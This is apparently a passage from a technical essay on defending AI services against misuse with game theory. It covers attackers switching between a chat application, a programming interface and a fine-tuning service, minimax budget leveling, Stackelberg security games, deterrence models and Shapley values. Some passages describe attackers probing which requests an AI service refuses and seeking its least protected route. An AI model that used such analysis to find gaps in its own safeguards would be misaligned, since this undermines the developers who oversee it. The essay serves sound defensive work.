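Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker reads the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too hard. That leaves the one in the middle. The attacks at the top now have no chance of happening, so the ranking became wrong because the attacker read it. The experts can't fix it by moving the middle attack to the top, because the attacker will read the new ranking and choose whichever attack is then in the middle.

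A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has little idea which attack would work may trust the defender's analysis and try whatever it rates most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have predicted the attack just as well, because the attacker would have followed that instead. Later records would seem to confirm the experts' skill, even though the experts had only told the attacker what to do.

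The attacker who always picks the middle is contrived. Still, the two cases show that the same published ranking can be entirely wrong or entirely right depending on how attackers use it, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate doesn't change the rate.

### The rejoinder and the response

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox (2011) quote the letter's main points and respond to them in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

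The letter called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they assess attack probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for what they themselves don't know, and pointed to the elite and ordinary attackers. Both sides have a point, because an analyst can average over the two kinds of attacker, but only if the analyst has thought of the distinction.

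Ezell and Collins also complained that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with "simple toy examples" would work on real terrorism problems. According to Brown and Cox, one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. It is enough to disprove the claim that the formula always ranks defenses correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator", and refuting that requires knowing how often the indicator misleads and by how much, which the examples don't show.

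The last dispute was over how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict the actions of other countries and leaders slightly worse than random guessing. The letter mentioned a US military system for predicting international crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of that system, which found that very simple models could come close to those figures by relying largely on what had happened in the previous period. Such models can miss every outbreak and every end of a conflict. A developer's records of attempt shares have the same weakness, because last month's shares may predict this month's very well until attackers switch routes, which is when the developer most needs the prediction.

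The exchange did not produce an agreed method. *Danger Zone*, a review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, still describes approaches to terrorism risk as "fragmented in both theory and practice".

### Deriving the probability from the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two positions. The defender still uses a probability for each attack, as Ezell and colleagues want, but calculates it from a model of the attacker's decision, as the review committee wanted. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, set out the method for several kinds of conflict. When the attacker can see the defense before choosing, it works as follows:

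1. The defender describes what the attacker may want and believe, using a range of possibilities with probabilities attached.
2. A computer draws one possible attacker from that range and finds the attack that this attacker would consider best against a given defense.
3. It repeats the draw thousands of times. The fraction of draws in which attack a comes out best is the estimate of p(a | d), the probability of attack a given defense d.
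4. The defender calculates the expected result of each defense with these probabilities and chooses the best.

In the first example, a defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists, who don't know if marshals are aboard, decide whether to attempt a hijacking. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of attacker and a 20% chance of facing another. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each class, the first attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39% of the time. The overall probability of an attempt is (0.8 × 0.84) + (0.2 × 0.39) = 0.75. On the defender's scale of outcomes, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. On that scale, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so even a large error in the 0.75 estimate would not change the decision.

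The terrorists' choice depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on without end. Standard game theory stops this regress by assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua consider that unrealistic for terrorism. They model each level of beliefs for as long as the defender has information about it, then use an uninformative distribution for the next level and check whether the recommendation depends on it.

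The method still relies on judgment, but about what attackers want and believe rather than what they will do. The defender can therefore describe the attackers once and simulate their response to every defense, without asking experts to estimate each response directly. Suppose the developer thinks that people who use the chat application (route A) differ in how much they mind moving to the programming interface (route B). The burden of moving is equivalent to losing between 0 and 0.5 in success probability, with all values equally likely. If the developer reduces the success probability on A to 0.05, B's is 0.35 higher, so the 70% whose burden is below 0.35 will move. If the developer reduces it only to 0.3, B's is 0.1 higher and 20% will move.

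### A number, a function or a set

The probability of a basic event such as "the attempt takes route A" can therefore mean several things, with different effects on the ranking.

If the probability of each attack is treated as a fixed number, like a failure rate, each attack's share of attempts stays the same whatever the developer does. This produces a single ranking of safeguards, which is right only as long as attackers don't respond.

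The probability can also be a function of the defenses, as in adversarial risk analysis. With the switching burdens above, hardening A to 0.05 cuts the risk by 32%, from 0.468 to 0.320, if everyone on the other routes stays there. Hardening B to 0.05 raises the risk by about 2.5% if the burdens of those on B are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. Their burdens must be at least 0.1, or they would already have left for A. Once B is hardened, A is better for them by 0.45, so seven in eight move there. The developer still gets a ranking, but it applies only to the present defenses and must be recalculated after each change.

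A developer with no basis for estimating the burdens can treat the probability as a set of possible values. If anywhere between none and all of the affected attackers may move, hardening A cuts the risk by between 15% and 69%, while hardening B could cut it by as much as 20% or raise it by as much as 6%. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which upgrade is better. But if the developer knows that the same fraction of attackers would move in both cases, hardening A is better whatever that fraction is. The set of possible values doesn't support relaxing the safeguards on the fine-tuning service (route C), because removing them could leave the risk anywhere between 0.480 and 1.

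### When secrecy helps

Keeping a ranking secret helps if attackers would otherwise use it to choose an attack. The attacker who picks the middle of five attacks needs the list to find it, and a plan to relax the safeguards on fine-tuning is less dangerous if nobody outside the company knows about it.

Rios and Rios Insua describe a case where secrecy about the defenses has a measurable value. A defender has divided resources equally between two sites, and the probability that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the site attacked. The attacker doesn't know the division but probably believes that site 1 has more. In the simulation, the defender does best by visibly moving 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2. Site 1 then has 35% and site 2 has 65%, but the attacker still chooses site 2 with probability 0.94. The chance of a successful attack falls from 50% to about 37%. If the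 attacker discovers the true division, however, they will attack site 1 with a 65% chance of success, so the defender would have been better off leaving the resources equal.

Publicity is better when the truth would discourage attackers. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about a defender's research and countermeasures may reduce the threat, and the missile countermeasures can deter only terrorists who have heard of them.

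Secrecy helps little against attackers who can test the defenses. In the example of the two plans, splitting the defense saves more lives even though the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. Anyone with an account can send requests to an AI service and see which ones it refuses, so the first person to try the fine-tuning service could discover that it lacked safeguards.

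## Minimax protection against the attacker's best reply

A developer that can't keep its safeguards secret can plan for attackers who know them and will take the best remaining route. It then needs a rule for dividing its budget among the routes, because hardening only one sends attackers to the next.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax rule

In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The three-route example is zero-sum if attackers want only to cause the harm and the developer wants only to prevent it. An attacker who takes a route then gains its success probability, and the developer loses the same amount. The attacker will take the route with the largest success probability, so the best the developer can achieve is

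value of the game = the lowest max(p of A, p of B, p of C) that the budget allows

The minimax allocation is the division of the budget that reaches this value. It makes the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared this problem with protection against chance, assuming that each unit of a limited resource lowers the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on the priority sites, where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to lower the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of proportional allocation.

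Suppose the developer has 30 units of budget, and each unit spent on a route cuts that route's success probability by 0.01. With attempt shares fixed, a unit lowers the risk by 0.0072 when spent on the chat application (route A), by 0.0027 on the programming interface (route B) and by 0.0001 on the fine-tuning service (route C). A developer who follows the fixed-probability ranking therefore spends all 30 units on A. The table compares this allocation with the minimax allocation and one proportional to the original success probabilities.

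| Units to A, B and C | Success probabilities afterward | Risk with fixed shares | Risk under best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 (fixed ranking) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.4 |
| 15, 12, 3 (proportional) | 0.35, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.328 | 0.35 |
| 20, 10, 0 (minimax) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.3 |

The minimax allocation does 0.045 worse than the fixed ranking if no attacker switches routes and 0.1 better if they all take the best route. The proportional division does worse than minimax in both columns, partly because it spends three units on a route that attackers would not choose anyway.

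### Leveling the routes

The developer can find the minimax allocation without a computer:

1. Spend on the route with the highest success probability until it is level with the next highest.
2. Lower those two together, keeping them equal, until they are level with the third.
3. Continue with the larger group until the budget runs out.

In the example, the first 10 units bring A down from 0.5 to 0.4, the same level as B. Each further 0.01 of protection takes two units, one for each route, so the other 20 units bring both down to 0.3. Route C gets nothing until the developer has used 70 units, when A and B reach 0.1. After that, each 0.01 takes three units.

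| Budget | Minimax units to A, B and C | Best route left by minimax | Best route left by fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 30, 20, 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 40, 30, 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 46.7, 36.7, 6.7 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Both methods allocate the first 10 units the same way. If the developer then follows the fixed ranking and finishes A before starting on B, the next 40 units add no protection against a best-responding attacker.

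Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give a formula for the same procedure. Let b be the damage from an attack on an unprotected site, a the reduction in damage per unit spent there, and θ the common level to which the defender brings the worst sites. Each site then gets

units = (b − θ) / a if b is above θ, and none otherwise

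The defender chooses θ so that the units add up to the budget. With 30 units, (0.5 − θ)/0.01 + (0.4 − θ)/0.01 = 30, which gives θ = 0.3.

The formula also covers routes that cost different amounts to harden. If a unit spent on B cut its success probability by only 0.005, the 30 units would bring both A and B down to 0.33. Once the two were level, two thirds of the remaining money would go to B because it costs more to harden. The two probabilities have to fall together here, whereas a ranking by benefit per unit would favor the cheaper route.

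As the budget grows, the minimax allocation never removes units from a route, so a developer can safely spend in stages. This can fail when there are two kinds of resource. In an example from Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, attacks on two unprotected sites would cause damage of 2 and 1. A defender has one unit of a resource that reduces the damage by 1 at the first site or by 0.6 at the second. The defender puts it at the first, which leaves damage of 1 at both. Two units of another resource then arrive, each reducing the damage by 0.8 at the first site or 0.2 at the second. The best plan is now to send both new units to the first site and move the old unit to the second, which leaves 0.4 at each. A defender who can't move the old unit can't get the larger damage below 0.68.

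Leveling applies to alternative routes, not to successive safeguards on the same route. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, shows that the ability to substitute one component for another benefits the attacker when any single failure is enough, and the defender when the attacker has to defeat every component. If a request through the chat application must get past both an account check and a filter, the developer can strengthen only the one that lowers the route's success probability with less effort.

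### Minimax importance

In the same game, the minimax importance of a safeguard is how much the value of the game falls per unit spent on that safeguard. Before the developer has spent anything, it is 0.01 for A and zero for B and C.

After 10 units, routes A and B are tied at 0.4. By the gap formula, hardening only one of them then gains nothing, so each has a minimax importance of zero. But dividing a unit equally between them lowers the value of the game by 0.005.

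A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the developer can cut spending on a route. If the developer took a unit away from A while the two were tied, A would rise to 0.41 and so would the risk. Route C also scores zero, but it has slack, so adding or removing a little spending there wouldn't change the risk.

Spending on a tied route can still look worthwhile to whoever is responsible for it. Suppose separate teams run the chat application and the programming interface, each responsible only for frauds on its own route. The chat team can drive attackers to the other route by spending one more unit. The total risk stays the same, but the other team then has a reason to respond. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, finds that separate defenders generally spend more in total than a single one would, because each gains partly by diverting attacks to the others.

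Leveling takes more units as the number of tied routes grows. If 50 routes were tied at 0.3, 30 units spread across them would lower the best one by only 0.006. For this reason, Bier calls defending large numbers of individual targets hopeless, and concludes that investment makes sense only where a defender can focus it on a few attractive targets.

Protecting a step that both routes share avoids the problem. With A and B tied at 0.3, identity checks that stopped one attacker in ten would bring both down to 0.27. Achieving the same reduction by hardening each route separately would take six units. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) includes this option in a model of strategic attackers, where the defender can spend on border defense or intelligence, which protect every site if they succeed.

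### Committing to a defense first

In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a defense first and the attacker chooses after seeing it. In the model of Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, both sides choose at the same time. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this difference in timing doesn't change the defender's strategy in a zero-sum game, so the developer can use the 20–10 split whether or not attackers can see it.

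When the two sides want different things, moving first can help the defender. Bier points out that a defender can always announce the defenses it would otherwise have kept secret, so it can do no worse by being open than by being secretive, and may do better by steering attackers toward less damaging targets. This argument assumes that attackers know what each target is worth and don't seek out well-defended ones for the challenge, as some computer hackers do.

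Stackelberg security games apply the idea to guards who can't be everywhere at once. The defender chooses how likely each target is to be guarded, and the attacker learns these probabilities and picks a target. For example, an attacker may learn that dogs patrol an airport terminal two days in five without learning which days. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) built on such a system at Los Angeles International Airport in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. They wanted a method that could also assign air marshals to flights, at a time when US airlines operated about 27,000 domestic flights a day.

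One of their algorithms uses the leveling procedure. It starts with the target that is most attractive to the attacker when unguarded, adds coverage until a second target is equally attractive, and then covers both. It stops when the guards run out or when one target has full coverage. In the second case, the attacker's payoff at that target can't fall any further, so more coverage elsewhere doesn't help. Similarly, if nothing could bring the programming interface below 0.35, twenty of the developer's units would lower A and B to 0.35, and the other ten would make no difference.

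### Attackers who can give up

In the calculations above, every attacker takes some route. Bier adds the option of not attacking. In that model, an attacker goes ahead only if the probability of success times its value exceeds the cost of the attack, including the risk of retaliation and the loss of other opportunities. If a fraud is worth $10,000 to an attacker and an attempt costs $3,500, the attacker gives up once the best route's success probability falls below 0.35.

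With this threshold, the minimax allocation of 30 units deters everyone because it leaves the best route at 0.3, so the risk falls to zero. If the developer puts all 30 into the chat application, the programming interface stays at 0.4 and no one gives up. Just over 20 units are enough to deter everyone if the developer levels the routes. Following the fixed ranking would take just over 55, because the chat application would use up 50 before the programming interface received any.

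The developer needs to know the threshold only to decide how much to spend, not how to divide the budget. If any division of a given budget would deter these attackers, the minimax division will, because no other division leaves them with a worse best route.

Attackers may also respond by trying less hard. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attacks on mobile networks in which the attacker chooses both a path and an amount of effort, and puts in more effort when the return is greater. If the cost of effort in the three-route example rises with the square of effort, then effort is proportional to the best success probability, and expected harm to the square of that probability. The minimax allocation then cuts expected harm by 64%, and spending everything on A cuts it by 36%, compared with 40% and 20% if effort stayed the same.

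The developer could instead make attacks by every route take more effort or money, for example by making it harder for banned users to regain access. According to Bier, this can increase or reduce the amount worth spending on hardening. When attacks are easy, an added obstacle makes hardening more valuable because the two together may now deter attackers. When attacks are already so difficult that few people attempt them, a further obstacle leaves less for hardening to prevent.

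### The least cost of deterrence

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate the cheapest way to deter an attacker who is searching for a flaw in an AI system. The developer's testing finds and removes the flaw at rate m. If the attacker finds it first, the developer repairs the system at rate μ, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker's search succeeds at rate r for each unit of effort. Each unit costs c, and the attacker gains v for every unit of time the exploit works.

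A very small effort e gives the attacker a chance of about r × e / m of finding the flaw first, and winning is worth v / μ on average. The effort therefore pays only if v × r / (m × μ) is greater than c. Each additional unit of effort brings less than the one before, so an attacker who can't profit from the first will make no effort at all. This gives the condition for deterrence:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

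Call the right-hand side θ (this is not the common level in the leveling formula). The developer can meet the condition with more testing, faster repair or both. If raising the testing rate by one costs κ and raising the repair rate by one costs η, the cheapest combination is

m = √(ηθ / κ) and μ = √(κθ / η)

If one of these is below the rate the developer already has, it leaves that rate alone and raises only the other.

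In one numerical experiment, the testing and repair rates both start at 1. With r = 1, v = 4 and c = 0.6, θ is 6.67. Each unit increase costs 0.6 for testing and 1.2 for repair. The cheapest way to deter the attacker is to raise testing to 3.65 and repair to 1.83, which costs 2.58. Deterring the attacker by raising testing alone would cost 3.40.

Deterrence may cost more than it saves. In another experiment, c is 1 and the developer loses 8 for each unit of time that the system is compromised. Deterrence is then the best choice only if testing costs at most 1 per unit or repair at most 0.25. If testing costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the developer should buy a little of each and accept that the attacker will win a third of the time. The average compromised time per opportunity still falls from 0.5 to 0.20, mainly because repairs are faster.

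Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not calibrate them to real attacks. Their simulation of the race gave a compromise probability of 0.498, compared with 0.5 from the formula, but it draws its waiting times from the same model, so it checks the algebra and not how attackers behave. The model assumes the attacker sees the developer's investment, chooses the most profitable effort and pays for it in advance.

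The model also has only one flaw and no alternative route. A developer that tests and repairs three routes separately would have to meet the condition on all three, or attackers would search the one it had neglected. In the paper's other results, the supply of flaws also matters. If the set of possible attacks is finite, each attack has a lasting chance of discovery, and repairs hold, the developer will eventually block them all. If the set keeps growing, the developer can eventually block each particular attack and still have at least one open at every moment, which is all a best-responding attacker needs.

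### Auditing AI systems with security games

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games for three decisions about AI models. During training, an auditor with limited time would use one to decide which human feedback to recheck, since some people who supply it may corrupt it deliberately. Before release, an evaluator would use one to divide reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a provider would use one to decide which models should handle which tasks. Randomizing the checks would make it harder for an attacker to predict what will go unchecked.

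The example for the evaluation game contrasts coding, where errors may be common but fairly harmless, with medicine, where they may be rarer but much more harmful. The "attacker" can be a person who exploits lightly checked areas or a stand-in for uncertainty about where the model will fail. The two cases need different treatment. The result of Golany and colleagues implies that an evaluator facing accidental failures should concentrate reviewers where they prevent the most harm. Treating chance as an opponent would spread the reviewers too thinly.

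Kim and colleagues did not test their proposal experimentally, and they acknowledge that the payoffs would be hard to estimate. To value an audit of training data, the auditor must estimate how much a corrupted example would change the model's behavior, using noisy data and annotators who may be colluding. An evaluator must quantify rare, severe failures and combine human reviewers with weaker AI models that make different kinds of mistakes. Records of past attacks are limited. An airport has a known set of terminals, but in deployment the list of tasks is open-ended and the payoffs can change quickly.

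Missing a route is a more serious error than misjudging a route's success probability. If the true success probability of the programming interface is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the 20–10 split leaves the attacker's best route with a success probability of 0.4. That is worse than the expected 0.3, but better than the 0.5 that would remain if the developer had spent everything on the chat application. But if there is a fourth route that the developer doesn't know about, with a success probability of 0.5, no division of the budget among the other three lowers the best-response risk.

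### When attackers want something else

A common objection to minimax is that it prepares defenders for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, when most attackers want something else. Someone who commits fraud for money, for example, has little reason to choose the method that harms the victims most. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that a prudent defender must assume that terrorists have all the information they need and will use it to maximize damage. Bier, however, considers it unrealistic to assume that both sides value targets identically, because an attacker may also care about publicity or the difficulty of the attack.

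Korzhyk and colleagues give a partial answer for security games in which the two sides' payoffs can differ, as long as more protection at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They prove that the defender's equilibrium strategies, those from which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice, are exactly the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff. The defender's Stackelberg strategies also minimize it if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Leveling is therefore still right, but the defender should level the attacker's gain rather than its own loss. The result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

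Suppose again that a success through B, the programming interface, does twice as much harm as one through A, the chat application. A developer who expects attackers to seek harm will equalize the expected harm of A and B. This takes 10 units for A and 20 for B, and leaves an expected harm of 0.4 on each. If attackers care only about success, the developer should instead make the success probabilities nearly equal, with B's slightly lower so that attackers prefer the less harmful route. With 19 units for A and 11 for B, the success probabilities are 0.31 and 0.29.

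| Units to A and B | Expected harm if attackers seek success | Expected harm if attackers seek harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19, 11 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

If all 30 units went to A, the expected harm would be 0.8, as in the earlier example where attackers moved to B. The developer could then reduce the harm by weakening A to 0.41, which would bring attackers back to A. Bier describes a target in this position as "too secure" and finds that a defender who can't improve the weaker target may do better to waste resources than to put them into the stronger one.

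The pessimistic division does 0.09 worse if attackers seek only success and 0.18 better if they seek harm, so it is the better choice if the developer thinks the chance that they seek harm is above one in three. In Bier's model, as in adversarial risk analysis, the defender has a probability distribution over what each target is worth to the attacker. Even without assuming the worst, the defender then spreads its protection because it may be wrong about what attackers want.

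## Why there may be no single ranking of safeguards

Leveling works when the developer can buy protection in small units, but many safeguards, such as identity checks, are all-or-nothing. When attackers switch routes, the value of each of these safeguards depends on which others are in place, so the developer may not be able to rank them once and work down the list until the money runs out.

### Safeguards that are worth more together

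Suppose the developer can harden any of the three routes until its success probability is 0.05. The table shows how much each combination of hardened routes lowers the risk, which starts at 0.468 with fixed attempt shares and at 0.5 under best response.

| Routes hardened | Reduction, fixed shares | Reduction, best response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.093 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.418 | 0.4 |
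| A and C | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.094 | 0 |
| All three | 0.418 | 0.45 |

With fixed shares, the reductions add up (apart from rounding), so one number per route is enough to calculate the value of any combination. Under best response, the reduction from hardening one route depends on which others the developer has already hardened. By the gap formula, hardening the programming interface (B) gives no reduction by itself, but gives a reduction of 0.3 once the developer has hardened the chat application (A). If the developer hardens B first, hardening A then gives the pair's whole reduction of 0.4.

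The order A, B, C still gives the best set of each size here. This always holds when the safeguards cost the same and each affects a different route, because the only way to make the attacker's best option worse is to harden the route with the highest success probability. But the individual scores can mislead if they are read as the value of each safeguard. A manager who rejected B because it scored zero would stop at a reduction of 0.1, when adding B would bring it to 0.4.

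### When the best pair leaves out the best single safeguard

When a safeguard affects several routes, there may not even be a single order in which to rank the safeguards. Suppose the developer is considering three measures that cost the same. Measure 1 is a filter that lowers the success probability of both A and B to 0.35. Measure 2 closes A completely, and measure 3 closes B completely. None of them affects the fine-tuning service (C), whose success probability stays at 0.1.

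| Measures bought | Success probabilities of A, B and C | Risk under best response | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0.35, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.35, 0, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

A developer with money for one measure should buy the filter, but a developer with money for two should buy the other two measures instead. No single ranking fits both cases, because the filter would have to rank first and also fall outside the top two.

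Recalculating the scores after adding each measure doesn't solve the problem. Once the filter is in place, adding just one of the other two measures doesn't reduce the risk, so a developer who adds one measure at a time would stop at a risk of 0.35. Adding both would reduce the risk to 0.1, and the filter would then make no difference.

If the shares were fixed, recalculating after each purchase would be enough. The three measures would reduce the risk by 0.121, 0.361 and 0.106, so the developer would buy measure 2 first. Measure 1, the filter, would then add only 0.013, because most of its benefit was on A, while measure 3 would still add 0.106. Buying measure 3 next would complete the best pair.

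*Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, gives a more extreme case. It studies problems such as placing sensors in a water network when an opponent sees the sensors and then picks the contamination scenario they handle worst. Suppose there are two scenarios and four sensors. Two sensors are specialists, one for each scenario, which score 1 in their own scenario and 0 in the other. The other two are generalists, which each add 0.01 in both scenarios. One specialist alone scores 0, because the opponent picks the other scenario. Someone who chooses two sensors by adding the best one at each step therefore picks both generalists and scores 0.02, while the two specialists together score 1. Weakening the generalists can make the first score an arbitrarily small fraction of the second.

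Within each scenario, sensors have diminishing returns: a sensor adds less when more are already in place. This no longer holds when the opponent chooses the worst scenario. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best score in every such problem with a fixed number of sensors. This matters mainly for long lists of options, since a developer with ten possible safeguards can have a computer check all 1,024 combinations.

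For larger problems, the method starts from a target and looks for a small set of items that meets it. It repeatedly adds the item that makes the most total progress across the scenarios, counting progress in each one only up to the target. It then raises or lowers the target depending on whether the set is small enough. With the three measures, if the target is a risk of 0.1, A is 0.4 too high and B is 0.3 too high. The filter removes 0.2 of this combined excess, measure 2 removes 0.4 and measure 3 removes 0.3, so the method picks measure 2 and then measure 3. If the target is 0.35, the method picks only the filter, which removes the whole excess. The method can need somewhat more items than the smallest possible set, but in a test on rainfall data from the Pacific Northwest it placed sensors much better than adding the best one at each step.

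Tan and colleagues also set all the defenses in an attack graph together, to minimize what an attacker who responds optimally can gain. They warn that assuming attackers follow a simple rule of thumb can be highly detrimental, because it ignores attackers' ability to adapt.

### Cutting links in a railway

The same difficulty arises in transport networks, with the roles reversed. In a transport network, an attacker cuts links and the operator reroutes traffic. With AI safeguards, the developer cuts the links and attackers look for another route, so the best links to cut correspond to the best safeguards to add.

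In a small network built to show the problem, traffic must pass through four groups of links in sequence. Each group has five parallel links with a total capacity of 25, and the group with the least remaining capacity limits the flow.

| Capacities of the links in the group | Best attack on the group | Flow left |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Cut the 9 | 16 |
| 8, 8, 3, 3, 3 | Cut both 8s | 9 |
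| 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | Cut all three 7s | 4 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | Cut all four 6s | 1 |

These are the best attacks on the whole network with one, two, three and four cuts, and no link appears in more than one of them. An attacker who began with the 9 and continued in the same group would leave a flow of 12 after two cuts and 8 after three, whereas the best attacks leave 9 and 4. Spreading the cuts over several groups would be even less effective, because only the narrowest group limits the flow.

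A ranked list can work better on a real network. In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross of the RAND Corporation mapped the Soviet rail system to estimate how much military material it could carry into Europe. On their figures, the maximum was 163,000 tons. The most damaging single cut lowers it to 127,000, and the best sets of two, three, four and five cuts lower it to 97,000, 73,000, 49,000 and 32,000. Each set contains the one before, so a single list gives the best cuts for any number up to five. The best set of six, which leaves 15,000 tons, includes only one of those five links. Seven cuts stop all traffic, and they include all five. The list therefore fails only at six cuts, but there was no way to know that without solving the problem for each number of cuts.

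The amount of traffic on a link is also an unreliable measure of its importance. In another small network, with a maximum flow of 20, one link can carry all 20 units in one arrangement of the traffic and none in another that achieves the same total. Removing that link leaves the maximum flow at 20, while removing a different one reduces it to 5. A high attempt share can mislead a developer in the same way if attackers have another route that is almost as good.

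A railway operator can use many links at once, so their capacities add up, while an attacker in the three-route example takes only the best route. The size of the losses in a railway is therefore a poor guide to AI safeguards, but in both cases the best set can change completely as the budget grows.

### Averaging over every order

Game theory has a standard way to turn the values of sets back into one number for each member. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the method for players who can earn more by cooperating. The players are assumed to arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the group's earnings on arrival. This is the only rule that satisfies a few simple conditions, including that players in identical positions get equal amounts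 and that the amounts add up to the total.

For the three routes, the players are the three hardening projects. There are six possible orders.

| Order of hardening | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.017 |

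The averages add up to 0.45, the reduction from hardening all three. They are a reasonable way to share credit for a finished program of work, or to divide its cost among the teams responsible. They also show that B is not worthless.

The developer can't use Shapley values to decide which safeguard to harden next. B has a value of 0.167, but hardening it adds nothing today and 0.3 once A has been hardened. Shapley's own example of gloves shows why. A left and a right glove sell for a dollar as a pair and for nothing separately, so each has a value of 50 cents. But a left glove adds nothing for someone with no gloves and a dollar for someone who already has the right one. The 50 cents is the average of these two gains and doesn't match what either person would gain.

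In the earlier example, the filter has a Shapley value of 0.083, and the two closures have values of 0.183 and 0.133. The closures rank highest and are the best pair, but the filter ranks last even though it is the best choice if only one safeguard is used.

A low value doesn't justify relaxing a safeguard either. The 0.017 for C is the value of hardening the fine-tuning service further, from 0.1 to 0.05, not the effect of removing the safeguards already there.

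Reliability engineers can easily borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory because the two fields study the same mathematical structure. In *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, Szajowski and Średnicka (2021) point out that a component corresponds to a player, and a cut set to a coalition that can block a decision. They also describe an importance measure that uses the Shapley value to divide a system's loss of reliability among its worn components. Analysts have begun to use the Shapley value for AI as well. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to attribute risk to individual factors.

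In machine learning, Data Shapley uses Shapley values to score each training example by its average contribution to a model's accuracy. A common shortcut is to keep the examples with the highest scores. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this sometimes does no better than choosing at random because the scores contain too little information. Ten items can form 1,023 non-empty sets but have only ten Shapley values, so two problems with different best sets can produce identical scores.

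Choosing the highest-scoring safeguards can go wrong when two of them do the same job. Suppose attempt shares are fixed and either of two filters would close the chat application. The filters would split the credit for removing 0.361 of risk, scoring 0.180 each, while closing the programming interface would score 0.106. A developer who chose the top two would get both filters, and the second would add nothing. According to Tian and colleagues, picking the top scorers works when the value of a set is close to the sum of its members' separate contributions. In that case, a simpler score would usually work too.

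### A frontier in place of a list

Security analysts can avoid the problem by scoring sets of defenses directly. An attack-defense tree extends the attack tree with countermeasures, and with the steps an attacker can take to defeat them. If each of the attacker's steps has a cost, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of defenses. Remove the attack steps they block, and add the cost of defeating any defense that the attacker can overcome.
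2. Work up the tree to find the attacker's cheapest reply. At an AND gate, add the costs of the steps, and at an OR gate, take the cheapest branch.
3. Record the attacker's cost next to the cost of the defenses.
4. Repeat this for every set, then discard any set that costs at least as much as another without making the attack more expensive.

The sets that remain form a frontier, which gives the best protection available at each budget.

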